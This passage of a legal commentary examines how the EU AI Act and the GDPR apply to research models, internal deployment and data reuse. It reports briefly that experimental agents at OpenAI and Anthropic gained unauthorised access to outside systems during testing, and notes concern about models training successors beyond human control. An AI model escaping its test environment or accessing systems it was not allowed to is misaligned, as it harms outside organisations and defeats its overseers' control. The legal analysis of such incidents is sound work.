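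A large research collaboration released the language model BLOOM in 2022. With 176 billion parameters and about 366 billion training tokens, it took roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train, so it is probably a general-purpose model. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, which makes it harder to call the release non-commercial. The licence allows commercial use but forbids some uses, including medical advice and the interpretation of medical results. The Commission could accept the medical restriction as a safety term, or find a ban on all medical advice too broad. It would not accept a licence limited to research. Because BLOOM was released before August 2025, its provider would have until August 2027 to meet any duties under the Act.

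### Publishing a modified model

Researchers often publish an adapted version of someone else's model. Under the guidelines, they become its provider if they have significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third limit on training compute is an indicator of such a change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that adapting a model makes someone a provider only in exceptional circumstances.

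Many developers don't disclose how much computing they used to train their models. If researchers don't know the figure and can't estimate it, they can use a third of the relevant general threshold instead. A third is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. Adapting a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of medical text takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the lower figure.

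A researcher who exceeds the limit has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the researcher must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models.

Removing a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests can take very little computing power, yet publishing the result could increase the risk considerably. The FAQ suggests that a team that does this would not become a provider. But the guidelines call the one-third figure indicative and name systemic risk as a separate ground for becoming a provider, so safety researchers who publish such models shouldn't rely on that figure alone.

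Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes over as its provider. For example, if a company turns a university's essay research software into an exam grader, the company has the provider's duties. Under the 2024 text, the university would still have to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. It is therefore useful to state this restriction on the repository page.

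### Precautions and their conflicts

Wernick and Meding discuss several ways to reduce the risk, but don't regard any of them as certain to work.

Researchers can publish a model's weights without an interface. This is the strongest precaution for a narrow model, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. Other researchers can still run the weights with a few lines of code. Omitting the interface doesn't help with a language model, because the Act regulates general-purpose models even when nobody has built them into a system.

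Researchers can also state that the release is for research only. Since the intended purpose largely decides whether a system is high-risk, Wernick and Meding suggest the label "pre-compliant research publications". The label has to agree with everything else the provider publishes. A press release promising that a university's new AI will help doctors find tumours could undermine a research-only notice on the repository page. Wernick and Meding also doubt that a label would protect the provider of a system with obvious dangers.

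Finally, researchers can restrict use through the licence, but a general-purpose model then loses the open-source relief. A research-only licence supports a university's claim that its language model is purely scientific and that the upload isn't commercial. If a court rejects that claim, the university must produce technical documentation, which an open licence would have made unnecessary. An open licence keeps the relief but weakens the university's case that the Act doesn't apply to the model at all.

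In most cases the university should choose the open licence, add narrow safety terms if the model needs them and explain the model's scientific purpose in the documentation. Wernick and Meding warn that limiting a general-purpose model to research would forfeit the relief. This is true if the limit binds users, but explaining why the team built the model doesn't restrict how others use it. To be safe, the university should also prepare the copyright policy and the training summary, which it would need even with the relief.

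A laboratory has less to lose by releasing a narrow model under a research-only licence. Under the 2024 text of Article 25(4), a supplier of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help it will give. People who publish such components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A laboratory that uses a research-only licence instead could lose this exemption if it lets a company use the component commercially.

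Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely priority for enforcement. They are more concerned that cautious legal departments will stop harmless releases. They want the Commission to say when academic publishing triggers the Act and whether research-only terms are effective. They also want researchers who do have duties under the Act to get the same concessions as small companies, such as simpler documentation.

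### Publishing the sepsis model

The hospital and the company can publish the weights and the research code without taking on a provider's duties under the AI Act, because the model isn't general-purpose and, without an interface, isn't an AI system. They therefore don't need to show that the upload is non-commercial. They probably couldn't, since the company plans to sell a product and the publication helps to advertise it.

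Researchers can publish the scripts for training and evaluating the model, but not the software that runs the ward's warning screen. Together with the weights, that software would give other hospitals a complete alarm to install, and medical device law already applies to such a product.

The repository page should state that the model is for research and not for patient care, and both press offices should describe it the same way. The company may prefer a research-only licence so that competitors can't sell the model. The AI Act allows this, and the company would not lose any relief for general-purpose models, because none applies here. The question of whether the weights could reveal anything about the patients falls under the GDPR.

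If another hospital downloads the weights and builds its own alarm, it becomes the provider when it puts the alarm into service. The company's further development stays exempt under Article 2(8), because nobody has yet released the system it is developing. For the same reason, the company can't use the publication date to claim that its product was on the market before the high-risk duties began.

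## Internal use of unreleased models by AI companies

AI companies often use their newest models for months before anyone else can. OpenAI used GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly, and Anthropic's staff worked with versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. Pistillo, who gives both examples, calls this internal deployment, which means that a provider makes a model or system available only within its own organisation. The evaluation group METR estimated in early 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

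The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Whether the Act covers it depends on several provisions read together. A company whose engineers write software with an unreleased model every day is doing more than testing it, and the work isn't purely scientific, so neither research exemption obviously applies. However, the company hasn't supplied the model to anyone else.

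### From own use to a model on the market

Pistillo first argues that the Act applies to AI systems that companies use internally. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes the provider's own use of it, as with the university's marking tool. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company, and a provider can intend a system for its own staff. A company that gives its Paris office a new coding assistant therefore puts it into service.

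This has few consequences for a coding assistant, because it isn't high-risk. The duties that matter most to leading AI companies, such as assessing systemic risks, concern general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place such models on the market, but doesn't mention putting a model into service.

Recital 97 may close this gap. If a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market" under the recital. The duties for models would then apply in addition to those for systems. On this reading, the Act covers the model inside the Paris office's coding assistant, even though no customer has ever used the assistant.

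Few important internal uses would fall outside this argument, because a company's staff can do little with a model's weights until someone builds them into a system. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on the company's Gemini models. Google has used it to improve its data centres, chip designs and the training of those models.

Pistillo also considers a more direct route, reading "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer some support. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include use for internal processes, alongside downloads and cloud services. An EU regulation on deforestation also defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo doubts this reading because it would erase most of the difference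 between placing on the market and putting into service. It also strains the ordinary meaning of the words, since a company that keeps a model to itself has not put it on any market.

### The texts on the other side

Pistillo uses the rule that a recital can't override an article against recital 109, and a company could use the same rule against recital 97. Building a model into an office tool doesn't obviously meet the definition of placing on the market in Article 3. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice judgment that held that a recital may help explain a legal rule but can't itself be one. To rely on recital 97, a court would therefore have to find that it explains the definition rather than extends it.

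Article 3(63) is a more direct obstacle. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An excluded model has no duties attached to it, however powerful it is. The exclusion ends when the company places the model on the market, and recital 97 may treat internal use as doing exactly that. Each side can therefore assume its own conclusion, either that internal use counts as placing on the market and ends the exclusion, or that it doesn't and the exclusion continues for as long as the company uses the model for research and development.

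Pistillo sees no conflict between Article 2(8) and the rest of the argument, because the article exempts work on a model before staff start using it but not the use itself. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes the same distinction and treats planning, initial training and later refinement as exempt. Pistillo's May 2026 commentary, however, leaves open whether the exemption covers all of these activities.

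The line between testing a model and putting it into service is hard to draw in practice. Anthropic described early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as available for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with more staff using them over time. An engineer who asks such a version to fix a bug gets work done and also learns how good the model is. A sensible criterion would be whether the company would continue the use if it no longer needed the feedback. By that criterion, a two-week trial by twenty engineers is still testing, but a tool that the whole company relies on is in service.

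Recital 97 itself contains three further sentences that bear on the question, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*:

- The duties for models don't apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and if people's rights aren't affected.
- General-purpose models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
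- The definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

Pistillo quotes the first of these sentences only in a footnote, although it limits the argument considerably. The European Commission turns that sentence into a positive rule in its FAQ, saying that placing on the market includes internal use that is essential for a product or service to third parties or that affects people's rights in the EU. The rule doesn't strictly follow, since excluding some internal uses from a duty doesn't prove that the duty covers all the others. Still, the legislators would hardly have needed the exclusion if they thought internal use never counted as placing on the market.

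The word "always" in Recital 97 probably overrides the exclusion for internal processes, which comes just before it. It is less likely to override the research exclusion, because a model outside the definition of a general-purpose model can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The recital's research exclusion is narrower than the one in Article 3(63), which doesn't contain the word "sole".

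If a court accepted the argument from recital 97, a company's internal uses of a model without systemic risk would divide roughly as follows:

| Internal use | Duties for the model |
|---|---|
| Testing it in a closed environment | None, because of Articles 2(8) and 3(63) |
| Summarising the company's own meetings | Probably none, as a purely internal process |
| Answering customers' questions | Yes, as part of a service to third parties |
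| Sorting job applications | Yes, because it affects applicants' rights |
| Writing code to train the next model | Disputed |

### Using a model to build its successor

The last case in the table is the hardest and the one that worries safety researchers most. Pistillo reports the concern that AI systems that design and train their successors could make capabilities grow very fast, until people could no longer understand or control the result. Anthropic already uses Claude models to help develop later ones.

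A company might finish model A and, before releasing it, use it to write training code for model B. Article 2(8) exempts research "regarding" a model before its release. Writing the code is research regarding B, so the Act imposes no duties for B yet, but it looks more like ordinary use of A. Similarly, a chemist's new balance is in service once the chemist weighs samples with it, even if the samples are part of an experiment. Pistillo reads the exemption this way, and the reading fits the wording well.

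Article 3(63) gives the company a better answer. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" and doesn't require the research to be about the model itself. The company is using Model A for development and hasn't released it, so on a literal reading, A is not yet a general-purpose model. Pistillo replies that A has already been placed on the market through the system built around it, but this raises the circular problem described above again.

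The exclusion for purely internal processes doesn't settle the case either. The company will sell B, so A helps to make a product for third parties. Whether A is "essential" for that product depends on how much of the work it does. A is merely convenient if engineers could have written the same code in a few more days, but the company would struggle to deny that A is essential if it depends on A for most of its experiments. The more a company automates its research, the weaker its defence becomes, which is at least sensible given what the researchers fear.

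Other texts show that legislators had this risk in mind. Recital 110 mentions models that train other models as a source of systemic risk, and the code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that providers should assess. But a provider can assess that ability in models it has already released, so these texts don't determine when the duty begins.

Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would distort the Act, which would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest. This argument is less persuasive because the Act would still cover the systems built around those models. The exclusion would remove only the additional duties for the models themselves.

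On the wording alone, a company has a good case if it restricts the model to research staff working on models. The case is much weaker if the same engineers also use it to write billing software, because research is then no longer the sole purpose. The scientific exemption in Article 2(6) is unlikely to help in either situation, because building the next commercial model is product-oriented research.

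### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect two days later.

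MLex (2026) reported that by early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

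Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. They had not opened as of 6 December, and a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If the Commission eventually fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which could then issue the first binding ruling on internal use.

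Several lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) expressly exempts. The exemption doesn't cover real-world tests, but that doesn't clearly help the Commission, because a model that breaks out of a closed environment isn't being tested for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption. Lagodinsky told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption covers such incidents, because the danger arises when the technology becomes available and not only when a company releases it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models, and says the AI Office can do little beyond imposing fines and can't keep a model off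 the European market. Article 93 does allow the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that power is little use against a model that never left the company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that escape into the real world.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Lagodinsky replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". The Commission's position is hard to defend for testing alone, because Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing if testing a model placed it on the market. The position is stronger if the companies' staff were already using the same models for ordinary work.

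The other possible ground, described to Bloomberg by people familiar with the matter, is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. This ground could apply even if internal use never counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's guidelines count everything a provider does with a model after the main training run begins as part of one lifecycle, and providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout it. A later version based on the same training run is legally the same model.

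A company might release a model in March and test an improved version in July. If both versions come from the same training run, the Commission can say that the model has been on the market since March and that the company's duties covered the July test. For a high-risk system, it makes sense to treat a new version as exempt until its release, but the Commission's broad definition of a model makes that harder to justify for the July model. If the July model came from a new training run, the Commission would have to show that the company had already placed it on the market in some other way, or wait for its release and then object to how the company had handled the risks before then.

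Companies must notify the Commission of a model that will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which supports the view that the Act can apply before release. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate the computing power before the main training run begins, so a notification can be due before training is finished. A company could answer that notifying the authorities about a model is different from following safety rules while testing it, and that under Article 3 a developer is a "provider" only if it places the model on the market.

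OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The duties for new models had applied since August 2025, so OpenAI may have broken a duty that the Commission couldn't yet enforce. The company would probably contest a fine for that period. The Commission has asked whether any affected organisations were in the EU. A victim in the EU would make the case more urgent, but wouldn't by itself show that anyone placed a model on the EU market or used it there.

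### What a ruling would mean for universities

A ruling based on the duty to assess systemic risk would hardly affect universities, because their models are far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A general ruling that internal use counts as placing on the market, however, could affect some universities.

A language model with 7 billion parameters that a university trains on 15 trillion tokens would exceed the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. If only the university's linguists study the model, Article 3(63) still excludes it, and the scientific exemption probably does too. But if the admissions office also uses the model to answer applicants, the university is providing a service to outsiders. Under a broad ruling, it would then need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These obligations would apply even though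 the university isn't a business, because putting a system into service doesn't require commercial activity.

Such a university would also have an odd incentive to publish its model's weights. The relief for open-source models covers only released models, so the university would have to prepare more documents if it kept the model private.

Most laboratories use or adapt other organisations' models and would not become providers under either ruling. How a court interprets "testing" in Article 2(8) matters more to them. If a court decided that a test loses its exemption when an agent gets out of a closed environment, a doctoral student's test would also lose it if the agent reached live websites by mistake. The student's model would rarely create any legal duties, but the university would have to check whether it did.

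A ruling for the companies would confirm that experiments before release are exempt even when they go badly wrong. Laboratories would have more certainty, though the GDPR and the criminal law on hacking would still apply to them. The ruling could also lead Parliament to reopen the exemption, as Lagodinsky suggests. Universities would then want any new rule on testing limited to models with systemic risk, so that it didn't cover ordinary experiments.

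For now, a laboratory can protect itself by testing agents in closed environments, keeping logs, and recording the date an experimental tool becomes part of everyday work.

### The sepsis model between the test and the sale

The argument from recital 97 doesn't apply to the sepsis model, because the model isn't general-purpose. The company can run it on lawfully held records to find difficult cases for training the next version, and doing so doesn't give the company a provider's duties.

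The hospital has to be more careful. If staff leave the alarm on after the ward test ends, the hospital is using it for patient care and has therefore put it into service, even though the company hasn't sold any copies. The hospital should switch the alarm off on the last day of the approved test, unless the partners have already met the requirements for everyday use.

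## What counts as scientific research under the GDPR

The AI Act does not regulate the training of the sepsis model, but the GDPR has applied since the hospital first copied its patients' records. The GDPR has no general exemption for research, though it relaxes several rules for scientific research. The partners therefore need to know whether their project qualifies.

The articles of the GDPR don't define "scientific research". Under Recital 159, the term should be interpreted broadly to include basic and applied research, "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work. A company's laboratory can therefore qualify, as can a university's.

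The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) limit this breadth, repeating its earlier position that the concept may not be stretched "beyond its common meaning". The EDPB adopted these guidelines as a draft on 15 April 2026 and accepted public comments until 25 June, according to Ísland.is' *Guidelines on data processing for scientific research*. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The EDPB took 25 months to finalise its draft *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, so researchers may have to work with the draft on scientific research for some time.

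### The six factors

The draft lists six factors for deciding whether an organisation is processing personal data for scientific research:

1. Method: the team works systematically by the standards of its field, for example under a research plan, and tests a hypothesis. Exploratory work can have a stated objective instead.
2. Ethics: the team follows the ethical standards of its field, which protect participants from harm and respect their autonomy.
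3. Verifiability and transparency: other people can criticise the hypotheses, methods, data and conclusions, and the team shares its results at some point. It may hold some things back to protect intellectual property or trade secrets.
4. Autonomy and independence: the researchers choose their questions and methods and are free to publish. They have academic or scientific qualifications, or work under someone who does.
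5. Objective: the team aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. It may also pursue commercial interests.
6. Contribution: the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

If a project meets all six factors, the EDPB presumes that it is scientific research. If it meets fewer, the controller has to justify the claim, which is more likely to succeed the more factors the project meets. The draft does not weight the factors or set a minimum number. A short guide to the draft, the EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), advises organisations to record in writing how their project meets each factor.

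The factors apply to a particular use of data, whoever carries it out. A university that predicts which applicants will accept a place is doing administration, even if a professor of statistics builds the model.

Work that supports a study can also count as scientific research. Extracting, filtering, labelling and pseudonymising records is research processing if it has a clear scientific objective, and so is running a database for researchers. In one of the EDPB's examples, an education agency gives approved researchers remote access to coded records about pupils. The agency requires ethical approval only for projects that use sensitive data, but the EDPB accepts the database as research because the access conditions meet "several of the factors". Evidently, a project does not have to meet every factor to qualify.

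### The start-up and the retailer

The EDPB also describes a fictional start-up, GSPM AI, that studies bias in generative models with a university faculty. A foundation funds the project on the condition that the researchers use established methods, undergo ethical review and make their results public. The researchers choose the hypotheses and methods themselves. The university's ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper.

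This is scientific research, even though the company may use the results commercially. The EDPB doesn't mention the sixth factor in this example, but a study of bias could easily add to what scientists know. Much of the start-up's case depends on its partners, since the foundation insists on publication and the university provides the ethics board. A start-up doing the same study alone would have to arrange an ethics review and commit to publishing.

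In a contrasting example, a retailer groups its online customers by what they buy and how often they return, to plan its marketing. Its own marketing experts do the work, nobody outside the company reviews it or sees the results, and the only aim is to sell more. The EDPB concludes that this isn't scientific research. Even excellent statistics would satisfy only one of the six factors, careful method. If the retailer gave the same sales records to an economist who studied how households react to inflation and published the findings, that use could well qualify.

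### A commercial language model

A harder case falls between these two. Suppose a company trains a language model on web pages and on messages that customers sent to its support desk. It sells access to the model, and it publishes test scores but not its methods or a description of the data.

| Factor | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Method | Probably met: engineers run controlled experiments on small models before they train the large one |
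| Ethics | Depends on what review the project undergoes |
| Verifiability and transparency | Not met: outsiders can't check or repeat the work |
| Autonomy and independence | Doubtful: the staff are qualified, but management sets the goal and decides what they may publish |
| Objective | Doubtful: profit is allowed, but the company must also aim to add to general knowledge |
| Contribution | Possibly met: the model may apply known techniques in a new way |

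The company can't show that its work is research just by citing recital 159. The recital expressly covers technological development and private funding, but it describes kinds of research, and it doesn't follow that all technological development is research. The third factor's allowance for trade secrets lets a team withhold part of its work. If it also covered a company that releases only scores, the factor would require almost nothing.

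The training is therefore probably not scientific research under the draft guidelines. A court might decide otherwise, because recital 159 doesn't require researchers to publish their results. The company would have a much better claim if it fully documented its data and methods, even if it still sold the model.

A team inside the same company might study how often the model repeats people's names from its training data, following an ethics protocol and committing to publish the results. That study can qualify as scientific research, but only for the data it needs, and a paper about the model does not make the whole training run qualify.

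If the company fails the test, it can still train lawfully under the ordinary rules. Failing matters most for the support messages, which the company collected for another purpose. The web pages were collected for training, so the company has less need of the special rule on reuse.

### Weak points of the factors

In its consultation response, CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, welcomed the draft because national authorities still interpret the research rules differently. The factors should reduce these differences, but they suit some kinds of research better than others.

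Independence is difficult to assess in commissioned work. A ministry that pays for a study of school absence chooses the question, but few people would call the study unscientific for that reason. A better test would be whether the ministry can influence the findings or stop their publication. The qualifications requirement could be a problem for patients' groups and amateur scientists, although a qualified supervisor solves it. Security researchers sometimes have good reason to delay publishing a flaw until it is fixed, and the draft allows this because it accepts results that a team will share later.

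A bigger problem is that the factors have no weights, so two authorities could agree that a project meets four of them and still disagree on whether that is enough. The two company examples are both easy, so they don't help much with such a case.

### Reusing data for research

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR forbids a controller to use personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which they were collected. For a new purpose, the controller normally has to carry out the test in Article 6(4). Under that test, the controller considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards in place.

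Scientific research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, so the controller can skip the compatibility test. A hospital, for example, can reuse patient care records in a study without first showing that research is closely enough related to patient care. When a controller passes data to another for the recipient's own research, neither of them needs to do the test.

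The presumption of compatibility covers the reuse of data for research, but it doesn't cover every reuse of data collected for research. A laboratory that has recorded volunteers' speech for a study must carry out the compatibility test before using the recordings to improve a commercial voice assistant.

Compatibility also doesn't give the controller a legal ground. Every use of personal data needs one under Article 6, such as consent or legitimate interest, and sensitive data also need an exception under Article 9. Recital 50 causes some confusion because it states that compatible reuse needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection, and that further processing for research should count as lawful. A quick reading could suggest that the presumption of compatibility is enough to make research reuse lawful.

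The EDPB reads the recital more cautiously. A controller can often keep relying on its original ground, but must check that this ground also suits the research. The check is most likely to fail if the original ground was consent or a legal obligation. For example, a public health statute may require a clinic to record certain infections, but that doesn't oblige the clinic to train a model on the records. The EDPB's reading fits the GDPR better, because lawfulness and purpose limitation are separate principles in Article 5, and a recital can't override an article.

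Another of its examples shows the two steps. A research institute collects social media posts to study a written dialect, and later wants to use them to develop a spelling app for a second study. The institute doesn't need to apply the compatibility test, but it must reassess whether it has a legal ground, which in the example is its legitimate interest. Developing the app counts as research here because the institute needs it to study how people's writing improves.

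### Keeping data for longer

Controllers normally have to delete or anonymise personal data once they have achieved their purpose for processing it. Article 5(1)(e) lets them keep data longer for scientific research, but it doesn't let them keep everything indefinitely.

A team can usually justify keeping its data while others check the results, for instance during peer review, or for as long as the standards of its field require. It can also keep data for future projects. The EDPB doesn't expect a complete research plan for those projects, but they must be reasonably foreseeable and the team has to name an area of research. "Early detection of severe infections in hospital patients" would probably be specific enough, while "future scientific research" would not. The team must also decide which categories of data the later projects will need, and regularly review whether it still needs the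 data and in what form.

The longer storage period applies only if the controller will use the data "solely" for research or for a few similar purposes, such as archiving in the public interest. A company can't rely on this rule for a dataset it keeps both for a follow-up study and for improving a product. The rule also doesn't provide a legal ground for storage, which needs one because it is a form of processing.

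### The safeguards of Article 89

As a condition of these advantages, Article 89(1) requires anyone who processes personal data for research to have appropriate safeguards, above all to make sure they use no more data than necessary.

If the team can achieve its purpose with data that no longer identify anyone, it must do so. Otherwise it should pseudonymise the records if the research allows it. The EDPB accepts names and other direct identifiers only where they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The sepsis team can't work with ward averages, because the model has to learn how individual patients' readings change over time. But it doesn't need names, and it can replace most dates with the number of hours since admission.

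Depending on the risk, a team may also need independent ethical oversight, confidentiality agreements, limits on further use and care over what it publishes. In the education agency example, researchers work on the pupils' records remotely and can download only aggregated results. The EDPB's short guide also recommends strictly separating research data from contact details, with contractual penalties for anyone who tries to re-identify people.

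The hospital plans to give the company a copy of the coded records. It would be safer to let the company's engineers train the model on the hospital's own servers, and the partners should have a good reason for sharing a copy instead.

### The proposed definition

The GDPR Omnibus proposal would add a definition of scientific research to Article 4 of the GDPR. The Commission's version, which Wyber quotes, begins with "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development and demonstration. The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. It may also serve a commercial interest.

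This covers the EDPB's factors of ethics, objective and contribution, but not method, verifiability or independence. The language model company would benefit considerably, because its secrecy and management's control over publication would no longer count directly against it. It would still have to show that it aims to add to general knowledge.

In other respects the Commission's version is stricter, since all three conditions are compulsory. This could be a problem for a team that repeats a published experiment and gets the same result, because someone could object that the team has added nothing new. Under the EDPB's approach, a project that lacks one factor can still qualify.

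Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, supports defining scientific research but objects to tying the definition to innovation. The association wants the definition to depend on the nature and methods of the work, and to recognise basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. EDRi saw the proposal as an attempt to widen the concept, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the definition's apparent removal from an early Council text.

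The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also warned about the rule on reuse in Joint Opinion 2/2026, issued in February. They insisted that compatibility must not be confused with lawfulness, a point the EDPB repeats in its April draft.

The member states moved closer to the EDPB's position. A recital in a Council compromise text of 21 May 2026 lists method, verifiability and independence among the signs of research, and warns against relying solely on the controller's own description of the work. Under the same text, research use of personal data is presumed compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected only if it respects the GDPR's principles and safeguards. Science Europe acknowledges progress in the position the Council adopted in October, but still wants changes.

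Parliament is divided, and its two lead negotiators on the file have proposed opposing definitions. According to Wyber, the definition from Aura Salla of the European People's Party follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats would limit the term to autonomous work in the public interest and delete the sentence on commercial interests. Some other members want to confirm that developing and testing AI can be research, some want to exclude it, and some want no definition.

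Excluding AI development from scientific research because of its subject would be a mistake. The start-up's bias study could lose research status because of the technology rather than any risk to people, however well the researchers worked. Opponents of a definition of scientific research worry that it would become a basis for weaker data protection. Wyber replies that without one, authorities and courts would have to keep drawing the line case by case.

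In October, Cornelißen reported in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations there have paused, so even that date looks optimistic. The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, has already changed its law. According to the ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), the amended law covers research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not. An EU project can't rely on the British rule.

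### Research under the GDPR but not under the AI Act

A project with a commercial aim can still count as scientific research under the GDPR. But Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts only AI made and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, so the same project may not qualify for that exemption.

In the sepsis project, for example, the partners can write a research plan, have an ethics committee review it and publish the results. They want to improve the treatment of a deadly condition, and they should explain in the plan what their model adds to existing sepsis alarms. The fourth factor, independence, needs the most attention. The project would fail it if the company could block a paper showing that the alarm doesn't work, so the agreement should guarantee the hospital's researchers the right to publish.

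With that guarantee, the training probably counts as scientific research under the GDPR. The company's right to develop a product doesn't change this, just as the start-up's commercial plans didn't. But that right gives the model a second purpose, so the partners can't rely on Article 2(6) of the AI Act.

The reverse mismatch can also occur. A company might build a model purely to study how neural networks learn and never publish the results. Article 2(6) doesn't require publication, so it could cover the model. But if the training data included personal data, the company would have trouble meeting the EDPB's third factor.

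For the sepsis partners, research status under the GDPR covers the study but not everything the company does with the records afterwards. If the company wants to reuse them to tune the product for its customers, it must carry out the compatibility test and find a legal ground. The close link between the study and the product would support compatibility, but the sensitivity of health records would weigh against it. The company also can't rely on the storage rule for research to keep its copy if it intends to use the records for the product. The agreement should therefore limit use of the copy to the study and set a date for deleting it.

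## Legal grounds for training on personal data

Research status relaxes some GDPR rules for the sepsis partners, but it doesn't permit them to use the records. Article 6(1) lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and a controller has to choose one before it starts. In its draft guidelines on scientific research, the EDPB treats four as the main grounds for researchers: consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest and legitimate interest. A legal obligation seldom applies to machine learning, because hardly any laws require anyone to train a model.

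| Ground | Who can use it | Where it tends to fail in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Teams that can reach people and offer them a real choice | Old or very large datasets; people too ill or too dependent to choose freely |
| Public-interest task | Public or private bodies whose research has a basis in EU or national law | Companies that no such law covers; product development |
| Legitimate interest | Private bodies, but not public authorities carrying out their tasks | Data that people would not expect others to reuse; intrusive collection with few safeguards |

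An exemption from the AI Act removes duties under that Act, but it is not one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data. Suppose a university laboratory trains a model on a bankrupt company's staff e-mails, purely to study how arguments at work escalate. Article 2(6) may take the model outside the AI Act, but the laboratory still breaks the GDPR if it has no legal ground for using the e-mails. It also cannot cite Article 2(6) as the legal basis for a public-interest task, because that article doesn't give anyone a task.

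### Consent

Consent must be free, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. It is often not free when the person depends on whoever is asking. The EDPB gives pupils, prisoners and unemployed people as examples, and advises controllers to choose another ground if they have any doubt. A pupil whose teacher asks to train an essay-scoring model on their homework may well worry that refusing will lower their marks.

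Patients can consent to research, but not if illness severely affects their capacity to decide. In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute studies how public bodies treat people with a neurological disease. A patients' organisation advises the institute that most of these people can decide for themselves, and the institute leaves out those who can't. Leaving them out may be acceptable in an interview study, but in machine learning it can produce a model that works worst for the sickest people, because they are missing from the training data.

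A hospital can't make treatment conditional on consent to research that the treatment doesn't require. Consent is normally still freely given when participants are paid for lost working time, but it may not be if the payment makes up a large part of someone's regular income.

Consent to take part in a study is separate from consent under the GDPR, though researchers sometimes confuse the two. Ethics rules and laws on clinical research require consent to take part in order to protect people's dignity and bodily integrity. A team can obtain that consent and still rely on a legal ground other than consent to process participants' data. It should then avoid a form that says "I consent to the processing of my data", since participants would reasonably believe that they could end the processing by withdrawing consent.

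When someone withdraws consent under the GDPR, the research team must stop using that person's data. It must also delete or anonymise the data unless another legal ground allows it to keep them. Processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the record from a table, so consent gives people less control over machine learning than over an ordinary survey.

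### Broad and dynamic consent

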